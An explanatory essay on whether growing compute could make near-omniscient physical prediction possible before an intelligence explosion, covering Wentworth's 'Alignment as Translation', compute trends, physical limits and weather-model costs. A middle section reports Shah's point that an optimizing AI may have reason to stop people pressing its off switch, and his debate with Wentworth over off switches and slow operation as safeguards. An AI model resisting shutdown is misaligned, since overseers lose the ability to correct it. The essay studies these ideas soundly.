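# Could growing computing power make near-omniscient prediction possible before an intelligence explosion?

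## The claim that cheap computing leads to near-omniscience

Near-omniscient prediction means accurately answering almost any question about the future of the physical world, limited only by unavoidable noise. The idea goes back to 1814, when the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, imagined an intellect that knows all the forces at work in nature and the position of everything in it at a single instant, and that can do the calculations this knowledge allows. For that intellect, he wrote, "nothing would be uncertain". It could work out the whole future and past from the present.

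Laplace's confidence came from astronomy. Edmond Halley had recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same comet, and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how the pull of Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path, and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun in early April 1759. The comet came back that year. Laplace concluded from successes like this that everything is equally regular. He held that a single molecule of air follows a course as fixed as a planet's, and that the two look different only because of human ignorance.

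He did not expect people to overcome that ignorance. He thought the human mind would stay "infinitely removed" from the intellect he had described. A comet is also much easier to predict than air, because it is one body under the pull of a few others and astronomers can measure its position well enough to follow it for decades. Air may obey laws just as strict, but this does not show that anyone could collect the data or do the calculations needed to predict its movement.

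The modern version of the claim is that cheap computers and cheap data will make near-omniscient prediction possible. Some readers will want to add that ordinary software could achieve this before any machine outthinks people. That claim about timing needs much more support than the original claim.

### Wentworth's argument

The best-known modern statement of this claim comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want. John Wentworth's *Alignment as Translation* (2020) starts from two constraints on technology, compute (processing and memory) and information (sensors and data). Both get cheaper over time, and Wentworth asks what would happen if their prices fell towards zero.

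Wentworth answers that software would then hold a model of the real world in microscopic detail, and computers would have the memory and processing power to answer any query about it. Their predictions would be nearly perfect except for quantum noise, the randomness in events at the scale of atoms. He adds that "this limit applies even without AGI".

Compute is the amount of calculation available or used. Engineers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic on two numbers, or in operations per second (FLOP/s). A simulation is a program that starts from a description of a system and applies rules, usually some simplified form of the laws of physics, to work out the system's state at each successive moment. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Rohin Shah, a researcher at the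 AI company DeepMind, defined it on the podcast TalkRL as AI systems that can replace humans at most economically valuable tasks. Special-purpose software, by contrast, predicts one kind of system, as a weather model does.

AGI should make no difference in the limit because, for a forecaster, intelligence is largely a way of saving effort. A physicist describes a gas by its pressure and temperature because following every molecule would take too long. If calculation took no effort, a simple program that moved every particle forward step by step would do at least as well as an intelligent one. Wentworth says something close to this in reply to a commenter who expected a machine to think in terms of objects at many levels, as people do. He agrees that it often would with limited compute, but says that modelling the lowest level directly gives better predictions when compute and information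 are abundant. In a later discussion, under his post *What's Hard About Long Tails?* (2020), he describes the ideal case as Bayesian reasoning over the microscopic state of the whole universe. A machine would assign a probability to every possible arrangement of the world's particles and revise them all with each new measurement.

The same reasoning works against the timing claim if computing costs anything. Cleverer forecasting then saves money, and an AGI is presumably the cleverest forecaster available. Wentworth accepts that, with equal compute and information, an AGI would presumably be closer to omniscience than other software. It could infer more about things that no available sensor observes, and it could run larger queries on the same machine. He leaves open how much closer it would get, and says only that it should be no worse "in a big-O sense", meaning that the computation it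 needs should grow no faster as problems get larger.

### What the argument leaves out

*Alignment as Translation* describes a limit in the mathematical sense, which doesn't specify how fast it is approached. It gives no date and doesn't say that the limit, or anything near it, will be reached before AGI.

Suppose compute doubles every year, so that it grows about a thousandfold in a decade. If forecast errors halve each time compute doubles, forecasts become about a thousand times more accurate over that decade. If errors halve only when compute grows a thousandfold, forecasts become about twice as accurate. Errors shrink towards zero in both cases, so Wentworth's limit holds in both. The limit argument therefore doesn't show which case is closer to the real world, or whether either is close to it.

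The post's early reception suggests that timing was not central to its argument. When Shah summarised it for the Alignment Newsletter, a weekly research digest he edited, he restated the premise as powerful AI systems moving closer and closer to omniscience, and left out the phrase "even without AGI". Wentworth saw a draft of the summary and replied that it captured the key ideas.

So the claim that special-purpose software will become nearly omniscient before an intelligence explosion goes beyond what he wrote. Nobody prominent seems to have defended it in print, though someone may well have done so in a little-read forum thread or preprint. Still, it is a natural inference from the post, particularly for someone who has watched computing get cheaper for decades and knows that weather forecasts have improved along with it.

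Commenters under the post doubted that any real computer could approach the limit, and *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues from chaos theory that some forecasts would be impossible for any intelligence.

### What "near-omniscient" could mean

The phrase covers goals of very different difficulty. Take the weather over Madrid one month from today.

On a strong reading, the predictor tracks the world down to its molecules or particles. It would predict where each molecule of air above Madrid will be at noon on the day in question, and anyone could calculate the rainfall or wind speed from the molecules. Laplace imagined this kind of predictor, and Wentworth's limit describes it too.

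On a middle reading, the predictor no longer tracks molecules but forecasts any large-scale quantity, such as the weather, prices or a person's choice, just as accurately and at any lead time. For example, it could forecast that rain in Madrid will start at about four in the afternoon and total six millimetres, and its forecast for a day next year would be just as definite. Most people who imagine software that can predict anything probably have something like this in mind.

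On a weak reading, the predictor forecasts as well as physics and obtainable data allow, however far ahead that turns out to be. The best possible forecast for Madrid might be a 25% chance of rain, roughly what a table of past averages would give. If no instrument could detect anything in today's atmosphere that determines whether it will rain, nobody can improve on that forecast. A weather service could therefore fully satisfy the weak reading without knowing whether it will rain in Madrid.

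These readings are easy to confuse. Someone may show that forecasts of a system are close to the best that physics permits, which supports the weak reading, and then talk as if next month's weather were almost known. Wentworth's exception for quantum noise allows the same confusion. The exception matters little if atomic noise stays at the scale of atoms. But if the noise can grow to the size of a storm within a month, even a predictor that started with the position of every molecule could give only probabilities for Madrid's weather a month ahead.

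### Human-level machines and the intelligence explosion

The other half of the timing claim concerns the intelligence explosion, which near-omniscience would have to come before. The term comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow that would leave human intelligence far behind. The term now refers to a rapid rise in machine intelligence far past the human level, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI.

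A machine can pass the human level without setting off an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Good's argument needs a separate premise for each step up. Chalmers allows that a disaster, a lack of interest in going further, or a deliberate decision to stop might prevent or delay a step; he calls these "defeaters". He also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", in which machines design faster processors and so think faster, without necessarily thinking better.

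Near-omniscient prediction could arrive after machines match people and still come before an intelligence explosion, if the explosion takes long enough to follow. For the later steps, Chalmers proposes "within decades" as a cautious estimate and thinks "within years" would also be reasonable, so the time available might be decades or only a few years.

On the strong reading, the predictor would itself contain human-level AI if one of Chalmers's arguments for human-level AI is right, and no measurement of computing power can remove this difficulty. Chalmers argues that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that an emulated brain would be an AI. By emulation he means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how it behaves. A predictor that tracks every molecule in Madrid tracks the molecules in about three million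 brains, so by this argument it already contains human-level AI, even if its builders don't call it AI. An operator could simulate ten years of work by a team of chip designers and read off their designs.

Philosophical objections to the emulation argument do little to support the claim that near-omniscience could come before AI. John Searle and Ned Block hold that an emulated brain might have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone, since a system changes the world through its outputs. Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose hold that no computer can reproduce human thinking. If they are right, the predictor contains no AI, but it also cannot predict people, so near-omniscience fails for a different reason. On the strong reading, then, near-omniscience cannot come before human-level AI and could at most come before the explosion. The middle and weak readings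 avoid this limit, at least in principle, since a program can forecast a city's traffic without emulating any drivers.

### Why the order matters

If very good prediction comes first, people will have it while they still make the decisions. They could use it to guide AI development by predicting what a proposed system would do before anyone built it. If the intelligence explosion comes first, machines will make the best forecasts and will also be better than people at acting on them. What weather models and similar models might have achieved on their own will then be only of historical interest.

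An intelligence explosion would also make the claim harder to test. Machines that far surpass human engineers would presumably design better processors and sensors, which would speed up the fall in prices that Wentworth's argument depends on. If near-omniscience arrived after that, we would learn something about superintelligence but very little about what cheap computing can do with special-purpose software.

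The claim also matters for safety. Some people hope to get much of the benefit of AI at less risk by building tools that answer questions and pursue no goals of their own. If such tools could become nearly omniscient well before AGI, it would matter a great deal whether they are safe. Wentworth thinks they would still be hard to use safely, and he wrote his post to argue this.

### When prediction is cheap, asking is hard

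Wentworth argues that if the limit holds and software can answer any question about the physical world, the scarce resource would be a way to tell the software what we want. The model represents the world as molecules, atoms and fields. It has no entry for "tree" or "human", and nothing in it connects the air vibrations of the spoken word "cat" with the cells that make up a cat. Somebody would have to define rain and the city's boundary in terms of molecules even to ask the question about Madrid. That looks feasible, but it is far less clear how anyone would define "a good outcome for the people who live there" in the same terms.

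Wentworth compares the task to translating English into Korean. People can translate by hand, which is slow and error-prone, and he thinks this is roughly what programmers do today. They can teach by example, but that is like pointing at trees and saying "tree" to Korean speakers who don't know they are being given a language lesson. They can pay for correct translations, but then somebody has to recognise a correct one. He expects AI to do the translating eventually, but people must first get the request to translate across, and the AI can't help with that because it can't yet interpret the request. He regards this as the central problem of alignment, and it applies to a pure predictor as much as to an ambitious robot.

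Shah liked the framing but doubted the conclusion. He wrote in the Alignment Newsletter that AI risk is hard to manage because the system is optimizing, which means choosing whatever best serves some goal. An optimizer may have a reason to stop people from pressing the off switch, while a system that has only misunderstood its instructions does not. If bad translation were the main danger, Shah would use an undo button and an off switch. In the comments under *Alignment as Translation*, he added that the system would also have to act slowly, and he compared these safeguards to the backup shutdown mechanisms in a nuclear power plant.

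Wentworth replied that optimization is enough to make a system dangerous, but that a system can be dangerous without it. A nuclear silo has no goals, for example, but a confusing control panel would still make it more dangerous. An AI that could make a virus or set off weapons might misread an instruction and do permanent damage before anyone reacted. He thought slowing the system down would help somewhat, but it would have to be slow enough for a person to double-check everything, which would make it impractical for most uses.

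By this point the two were disagreeing about rare errors. Shah guessed that operating slowly and reversibly would eliminate about 95% of the problems. Wentworth answered that solving 95% of them might deliver less than 10% of the value, perhaps less than 1%, and might remove just as little of the risk, because the remaining 5% could include deadly failures too rare to show up in testing. Shah proposed using the 95% system to help build a 99% system, and so on. Wentworth thought progress would more likely go from 95% to 96% to 96.5% and then stall. Shah said he had the opposite intuition but no good argument for it.

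Wentworth wrote *What's Hard About Long Tails?* largely to make this point. It opens with an imaginary fire insurer whose claims have a "long tail", meaning that larger and larger fires occur at longer and longer intervals. If the probability density of a claim of size *x* falls off as *x*^(−1.5), every claim is finite and the probabilities sum to one, but the average claim is infinite. If the insurer prevents every fire of the sort that comes once a year, the average will still be infinite, and the insurer will have lost the warning signs those fires provided.

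Commenters pointed out that real insurers cap their liability, which makes the average finite again. Wentworth agreed that most long tails in practice have another source, a very large number of unrelated rare failures. In a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, where any six might interact in some new way, he counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where a fault could occur. Engineers who repair faults as they appear will never get through that many. A commenter fairly objected that a huge number of possible failures does not make failure likely, and the post has no data on how often the unrepaired faults would come up.

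Shah and Wentworth ended in broad agreement. Under *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, Shah called the argument somewhat persuasive against his earlier view that testing and reversibility would be enough if alignment is about translation. He still thought it very hard to cause an existential catastrophe by accident. Wentworth saw a strong chance that good predictive power would bring good alignment at realistic levels of data and compute. He worried that this must fail past some threshold, and that nobody has a model of where that threshold lies.

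Both arguments need some adjustment for software that only predicts. Such software takes no action itself, so harm comes when people act on the answer to a question they did not quite mean to ask. Wentworth's concern about irreversible errors still applies, because switching off the predictor will not take back a virus that somebody has already released on its advice. But people now decide whether to take the irreversible step, and they can choose to take it slowly, which is more or less Shah's remedy applied to the user instead of the machine.

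### The premises of the timing claim

The interface problem affects what near-omniscient prediction would be worth. It has no bearing on when such prediction would arrive. For that, the claim needs a series of other things to be true, and not every reading needs all of them. The weak reading makes no demand on how fast errors grow, because it accepts whatever lead time they leave. Good shortcuts could also make up for simulations that cost too much, except on the strong reading, where the detail is the whole point. With those allowances, the premises are these:

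1. Computing power keeps growing quickly, and for long enough, before physics or cost stops it.
2. Each increase in compute buys a useful increase in the detail of a simulation, so that the detail a question requires becomes affordable.
3. Instruments can supply a good enough starting state, meaning the estimate of the present from which a forecast begins.
4. Small errors in the starting state grow slowly enough that the forecast is still worth having at the lead time somebody wants.
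5. Where full simulation stays out of reach, programs can predict large-scale outcomes without following every part.
6. People, and the events that depend on them, are predictable too.
7. The forecaster does not upset its own forecasts, either because people react to them or because it belongs to the world it is trying to predict.
8. Special-purpose software gets through all of this before an intelligence explosion begins.

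## How fast computing power is growing and where physics stops it

For decades computing power has grown roughly exponentially, multiplying by a similar factor each year. If C0 is the amount of compute today and T is the time one doubling takes, the amount after a time t is

C(t) = C0 × 2^(t/T)

If the doubling time T is nine months, compute grows sixteenfold in three years, but if T is two and a half years, it grows only a little more than twofold. Both values describe real trends in computing hardware today, so the growth of compute for simulation depends heavily on which one applies.

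### Growth in AI computing

Most of the recent growth has been in AI chips. The research institute Epoch AI measures their computing power in "H100-equivalents", named after a chip Nvidia released in 2022. Its *AI Chip Sales* database rates every other chip by comparing its specified number of 8-bit operations per second with the H100's.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing capacity sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about six times a year. Growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between chip generations. The total stock has grown at a similar pace. It tripled during 2025 to about 20 million H100-equivalents sold, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

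The computing power of the largest single data center has grown faster still, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. Meta's Prometheus held the record in May 2026 with the equivalent of 760,000 H100 chips, and SpaceX's Colossus 2 was due to reach 1.1 million in July. The largest site planned for January 2028 would have 3.7 million. If nobody announces a larger one, growth would slow to a doubling about every ten months.

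Performance per dollar has improved much more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that it has risen 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s.

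Capacity sold doubles every nine months, while the capacity a dollar buys doubles every 1.7 years, and growth in spending explains most of the difference. If capacity sold grows by a factor of 2.5 a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much, spending must be growing by a factor of about 1.7 a year. That is close to the 70% annual growth in capital spending that Epoch AI reports for the largest cloud companies.

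Performance per dollar is the measure that tests Wentworth's argument, which is about falling prices. Its growth is also the most likely to last, since budgets can't outgrow the economy forever. The size of the largest site matters for a single big simulation, which divides space among thousands of processors. These must swap results with their neighbours after every time step, so chips scattered over several continents would spend most of their time waiting for data. The worldwide stock matters mainly for running many separate simulations at once.

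All of these figures count 8-bit operations at their theoretical peak, however, and most physical simulation needs something else.

### Why scientific computing lags behind

Scientists run their largest simulations on supercomputers, which the TOP500 list ranks twice a year. The ranking is based on how fast each machine solves a huge set of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, a test called HPL. The November 2026 list has the same top ten as June's and only 27 new systems out of 500, the fewest ever by a wide margin (TOP500, 2026). LineShine, a Chinese machine in Shenzhen, leads with 2.198 exaflop/s, or 2.198 × 10^18 operations per second.

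The list is incomplete because China's national laboratories and the supercomputing center at the University of Illinois don't submit results for many of their machines (The Next Platform, 2025). Still, the slowdown was already visible in November 2025, when the 45 new machines added about half as much capacity as the new machines of June 2025 and about a third as much as those of November 2024.

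HPL scores can also overstate how fast these machines run scientific simulations. A second test, HPCG, solves equations in which each unknown depends on only a few neighbours, as the temperature at one point in a simulated atmosphere depends mostly on the points next to it. LineShine scores 0.022 exaflop/s in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) ranking, which is 1% of its HPL score. The American machine El Capitan also reaches about 1%. Japan's older Fugaku reaches 3.6%, because its designers gave it more memory bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed.

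Memory traffic accounts for most of the gap. In HPL, a processor can fetch a block of numbers once and use each one hundreds of times. In HPCG, it does one multiplication and one addition with each number it fetches, then needs the next. Each of LineShine's processors has fast memory that delivers about 4 terabytes per second, according to a June 2026 report by the computer scientist Jack Dongarra (Dongarra, 2026). A 64-bit number takes up eight bytes, so at most half a trillion numbers arrive each second, enough for a trillion operations. The processor's theoretical peak is about 60 trillion operations per second, so it can't exceed 2% of its peak on this kind of work, however well the program is written. The bookkeeping that records where each number belongs lowers that limit further.

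The HPCG record has grown very slowly. Fugaku set it at 16.0 petaflop/s in November 2020, El Capitan later raised it to 17.4, and LineShine reached 22.0 in June 2026. The record therefore rose less than 40% in five and a half years, a rate that would double it in about twelve years. The HPL record grew fivefold over the same period. The HPCG trend rests on only three record-holders, and an unlisted machine may well be faster. But of the figures here, HPCG comes closest to measuring what a simulator needs, and it has grown many times more slowly than AI compute.

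### Low precision and attempts to make up for it

Numerical precision is a separate problem. A 64-bit number holds about sixteen decimal digits, while an 8-bit number holds about one. If a climate model added a hundredth of a degree to a temperature of 290 kelvin at each step, rounding in 8-bit arithmetic would erase each addition, and the simulated air would never warm.

Neural networks tolerate rounding much better, because their outputs depend on sums over huge numbers of rough values and training can compensate for some of the error. So chip designers have added support for shorter numbers, which need smaller circuits and less memory traffic. As a rule of thumb, halving the precision doubles a chip's speed. According to Epoch AI, the usual AI formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little or no room for more gains of this kind. Part of the past decade's growth in AI compute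 was therefore a one-off gain that did not speed up programs that need high precision.

Nvidia's chips have stopped getting faster at general 64-bit work. Their peak speed rose 8.3-fold between 2012 and 2020, according to The Next Platform's *Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision*, and reached 33.5 teraflop/s (trillion operations per second) with the H100. The next generation, Blackwell, fell to 30. The newer Rubin chips offer about 33, according to Briefly's *How Nvidia is using emulation to turn AI FLOPS into FP64*.

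Nvidia responds by emulating high precision on low-precision circuits. The main technique, the Ozaki scheme, works like long multiplication. Software cuts each 64-bit number into short pieces, the chip multiplies the pieces exactly, and software adds up the partial results in their proper places. This raises Rubin's 64-bit throughput from 33 teraflop/s to as much as 200. Argonne National Laboratory's *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation* cites speedups of up to 13.2 times on Blackwell, and *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) shows that the method works even on 4-bit circuits.

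These speeds apply to multiplying large, dense matrices. *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* (2026) finds that only a limited share of the 64-bit work in real applications fits that description well enough to benefit, and that emulation can triple the memory a matrix product takes up. Dataconomy reported that Nvidia's rival AMD also expects emulation to reduce accuracy in some materials and combustion codes, where small errors have large effects. AMD has a commercial reason to criticize emulation, because it sells chips with fast native 64-bit arithmetic.

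*FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (2026), by contrast, proposes rewriting the neighbour-to-neighbour updates typical of physical simulation as matrix products, so that 8-bit circuits can do them at 64-bit accuracy. If this works broadly, scientists will lose little when chipmakers neglect 64-bit hardware. But it would not close the gap between HPL and HPCG, because faster arithmetic doesn't help a processor that is waiting for data, and a method that uses more memory may make the wait longer.

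Some simulations can also use numbers with fewer digits. NVIDIA reports that emulating 32-bit arithmetic makes the matrix products in ecTrans, a weather forecasting library, 2.4 times faster with no loss of accuracy.

AI hardware could also help simulators through sheer quantity. CHIE-4, a SoftBank machine made of about 4,000 Nvidia B200 chips, scores 0.0038 exaflop/s on HPCG, or nearly a trillion operations per second per chip. A site the size of Colossus 2 has the computing power of roughly half a million such chips. A simulation that used them all without loss, which no real program does, would run about twenty times faster than on LineShine. That is a gain of about four doublings with existing hardware. The main obstacle is cost. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a somewhat smaller site, with 700,000 H100-equivalents, at $35 billion, and the owners of such sites have so far preferred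 to use them for AI.

### Projections to 2030 and after

*International AI Safety Report 2026* describes continued exponential growth in AI compute as technically feasible until around 2030, and reports that experts disagree about what happens after that. If capacity sold per quarter kept growing by a factor of 2.5 each year for four more years, it would be about 39 times larger. If spending stayed flat and only performance per dollar improved, at 49% a year, it would grow about fivefold over the same period.

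Electricity forecasts suggest something in between. The International Energy Agency puts worldwide data center capacity at 120 gigawatts and expects another 120 by the end of the decade, with three quarters of the addition for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. AI sites used some tens of gigawatts in late 2025. If they use about 40 gigawatts today, adding 90 would roughly triple that.

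The chips will also do more computation per watt, though how much more is uncertain. Epoch AI says efficiency improves by 40% a year, which would double it in about two years, but also says it doubles every 2.7 years. The slower rate better fits Epoch's own example, a 2024 chip that does three times as much per watt as one from 2020. Over four years, efficiency would nearly triple at the slower rate and nearly quadruple at the faster one. Combined with about three times the power, that gives roughly nine to twelve times the compute by 2030, between a quarter and a third of what the current trend would deliver.

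Even that much power may be hard to connect. The International Energy Agency considers the grid a significant bottleneck because transmission lines can take three to five times as long to build as the power plants they serve. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, Broadcom Shielded From US Power Crunch; Memory Makers Exposed* reported that Morgan Stanley expects American data center developers to be about 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028. Companies can avoid some of these limits by building abroad or running their own turbines, but turbines are also in short supply.

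*Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) gives a less restrictive estimate: 1% of the world's electricity, at the efficiency of recent chips, would support about 10^23 operations per second. The 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 already provide around 4 × 10^22, so this limit is little more than one doubling away. But the limit can rise, because AI could use more than 1% of the world's electricity and chips keep improving.

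Shortages of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory also limit chip production. The four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). AI companies can therefore still take logic production away from phones and laptops, but for more packaging and memory they have to wait for new factories, which take years to build. The HPCG test shows that simulations are short of high-bandwidth memory too, so people running them will be competing with AI companies for it.

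Money may run out before any of these limits is reached. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI expects the leading AI developers to use most of the world's AI compute within a few years if they keep growing faster than the industry. For their compute to keep quadrupling every year after that, the industry would have to more than double its spending annually, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

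An economic boom of that size would probably mean that AI was already doing a large part of human work, so compute growth that depends on such a boom may come too late to make near-omniscient prediction possible before an intelligence explosion.

### The physical limits

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. Erasing a bit must release heat because it turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. The minimum is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) times the temperature times the natural logarithm of 2, or about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature.

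LineShine draws 42.2 megawatts, according to TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) list, which works out to 19 picojoules (1.9 × 10^−11 joules) per 64-bit operation. Adding two 64-bit numbers produces one, so a computer that discards its inputs erases at least 64 bits. Landauer's minimum for erasing 64 bits is about 1.8 × 10^−19 joules. LineShine uses a hundred million times as much, so efficiency could double about 27 times before reaching that minimum.

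Ordinary chips will stop far short of this. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the limit for CMOS, the transistor technology in practically all of today's processors. It adds up the energy that transistors need to switch, the energy that charges the wires between them, and the energy lost to leaking current. Its central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023, or between seven and eight doublings. At the rates Epoch AI gives, efficiency has doubled about once since then, and the remaining six or so doublings would last until roughly 2040. The estimate is uncertain, but an error of a factor of ten in either direction would change the number of remaining doublings by only about three.

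Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, so a computer that erases less could do more computing with the same energy. Physicists have designed reversible computers that in principle erase almost nothing, but nobody has built one that competes with an ordinary processor. Cooling a computer also lowers the minimum energy needed to erase information, but the refrigerator uses at least as much energy as the computer saves.

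Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) calculates how fast one kilogram of matter could compute, whatever the technology. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E to change from one distinguishable state to another at most 2E/(πħ) times per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If the whole kilogram counts as energy, by E = mc², the limit is 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, about 108 doublings beyond the whole of LineShine. Lloyd counts elementary operations on single bits, and a 64-bit multiplication takes thousands of those, so a fairer comparison would subtract a dozen or so doublings. His computer would be a plasma at hundreds of millions of degrees, and he offered it as a bound, not a design.

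The table lists these limits and a simpler one, the world's electricity supply. The world generates about 30,000 terawatt-hours a year, enough to run about 81,000 LineShines.

| Limit | What it restricts | Doublings left |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (CMOS) chips | Operations per joule | About 6 |
| All the world's electricity, at LineShine's efficiency | Total speed in 64-bit arithmetic | About 16 |
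| Landauer's minimum, 64 bits erased per operation | Operations per joule | About 27 |
| Lloyd's bound for one kilogram | Operations per second | About 108, or some 95 in 64-bit operations |

The doublings in the electricity row can be added to those in either efficiency row, because electricity supply and chip efficiency are separate factors. A civilisation that used all of today's electricity for simulation, with the best possible ordinary chips, could compute about four million times faster than LineShine, a gain of about 22 doublings. With chips at Landauer's minimum, the gain would be about 43 doublings.

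### Does the falling cost curve settle the matter?

Numbers like these are relevant to an exchange in the comments on *Alignment as Translation*. A critic objected that a finite computer can't contain a fine-grained model of the whole universe, and that cheap computing at the margin doesn't make a planet-sized computer cheap, because hardware costs more as its materials run short. Wentworth replied that his claim was about a limit, just as e^(−x) gets arbitrarily close to zero without reaching it.

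The critic answered that it takes more than one atom to represent an atom, and that costs would start to rise as resources ran out. Wentworth said this described the cost of extra computing at one moment, whereas his argument depended on how the whole cost curve moves over time. His example was Moore's law, with the cost of compute halving every 18 months. The critic's final reply was that this works until you hit a hard limit, such as a lack of resources.

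Wentworth's description of the curve has held up fairly well. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, which is close to his 18 months and within the margin of error, though the longer-run figure of 2.5 years fits less well. He is also right that a shortage at a given moment doesn't stop prices falling over time. Companies are short of chips today, but a dollar still buys more computing than it did two years ago.

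The price of computing has fallen exponentially so far, but it need not fall to zero, because every operation on an ordinary chip uses energy that someone has to pay for. A better formula for the price of an operation would be a × 2^(−t/T) + b, where b is the cost of the least energy an operation can take. For the past half-century b has been too small to notice. Ordinary chips have only about six doublings of efficiency left, so b will start to matter within a couple of decades unless someone invents a different kind of computer or electricity becomes far cheaper.

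The critic's remark about atoms is wrong as a law of physics, but it understates how limited the memory that people can build is. Lloyd calculated that his one-kilogram computer could store about 10^31 bits, or hundreds of thousands per atom. LineShine has about 13 petabytes of memory. At 48 bytes per molecule, all of it could store the positions and velocities of the air molecules in a cube about a fifth of a millimetre across.

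Wentworth's reply holds for his limit, but the timing claim depends on how far the curve falls before it flattens. On the strong reading, ordinary chips have no hope of covering the remaining distance. Six more doublings of LineShine's memory would widen the cube of air to just under a millimetre.

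## What a more detailed simulation costs

Weather and climate models divide the atmosphere into cells and store a few averages for each one, such as temperature, pressure, humidity and wind, instead of tracking molecules. At every time step, the model uses the laws of fluid motion to calculate how much air, heat and moisture passes between neighbouring cells, then updates the averages. The distance between neighbouring cells is called the grid spacing. At a spacing of 1 km, a single layer around the Earth has about 510 million cells, according to *Earth Virtualization Engines* (2023), and a model has dozens of layers.

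Such a program can't represent anything smaller than a cell. A cloud 300 metres wide is lost in the averages of a cell 1 km across, so modellers add a formula, called a parameterization, that estimates the combined effect of small clouds from those averages. A finer grid needs fewer of these formulas but more arithmetic.

### The price of halving the spacing

If modellers halve the spacing, they need twice as many cells from east to west and twice as many from north to south, which makes four times as many in all. They also have to shorten the time step. Each cell exchanges air only with its neighbours, so the program goes wrong if a gust crosses more than about one cell in a single step. A jet-stream wind of 100 metres per second takes 12.5 seconds to cross a cell of 1.25 km and half that to cross one of 625 metres. Twice as many steps on four times as many cells is eight times the work.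 *Communicating Risk with Possibility, Not Probability* (2024) writes the rule as

C ∝ L² / Δx³

where C is the cost, L the width of the region and Δx the spacing. If the layers also become half as thick, the exponent rises from 3 to 4 and the work grows sixteenfold.

Real models fall between the two figures. Geoffroy and Saint-Martin (2025), in *Global Kilometer-Scale Simulations with ARP-GEM2*, ran a French atmospheric model at grid spacings of 2.6 km and 1.3 km, with 72 layers each time. The model simulated 173 days per real day on 145 computing nodes at the coarser spacing and 46 on 361 nodes at the finer one, so each node simulated about a ninth as many days at the finer spacing. Modellers often use a factor of ten as a rule of thumb, because they usually add layers or processes when they refine the grid. RealClimate (2022), a blog by climate scientists, and Russo (2025), writing for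 the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, give that figure.

Better numerical methods can reduce the computation a simulation needs. ARP-GEM2 uses time steps of 120 seconds at a grid spacing of 1.3 km, while the German model ICON uses steps of 10 seconds at nearly the same spacing. But a longer time step reduces the computation only once, and halving the grid spacing again still multiplies it by the same factor as before.

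A thousandfold increase in compute, or about ten doublings, makes the grid only ten times finer if the layers keep the same thickness, and less than six times finer if they become thinner too.

### ICON at 1.25 km

*Computing the Full Earth System at 1 km Resolution* (Klocke, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) describes the most complete simulation of the Earth at about this level of detail, run with the ICON model. The simulation covers the atmosphere, land, vegetation, ocean and sea ice, and follows carbon through all of them. The atmosphere alone has 90 layers of 336 million cells each, about 30 billion cells in total. On 20,480 processors of JUPITER, a supercomputer in Jülich, Germany, the model simulated 145.7 days for each day it ran, updating every cell of air about fifteen times a second. The team used 85% of JUPITER and won the 2025 Gordon Bell Prize for Climate Modelling, according to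 the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology's *ICON team receives international recognition for groundbreaking achievements in high-performance computing*.

The speed comes from a run of three simulated hours that wrote no results to disk until the end, so a production run may be slightly slower. It is still a large advance on earlier records. Klocke and colleagues used the rule of eight to convert those records to the same spacing, and found that the American model SCREAM would have simulated 26 days per day and the Japanese model NICAM 17, though each ran on a different machine.

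Much of the gain came from programming. Each JUPITER processor combines a graphics chip with an ordinary one, and the team ran the atmosphere on the graphics chip. The ocean changes slowly and can be simulated in longer time steps, so running it on the ordinary chip at the same time added almost no run time. The team also used a tool to rewrite the central part of the code automatically, which cut index lookups per grid point by a factor of eight.

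ICON closely fits the rule. Between its 10 km and 1.25 km versions, the number of cells grows 64-fold and the time step shrinks from 75 seconds to 10, so the work grows 480-fold. Under the rule, halving the grid spacing three times would increase the work 512-fold, a factor of eight each time.

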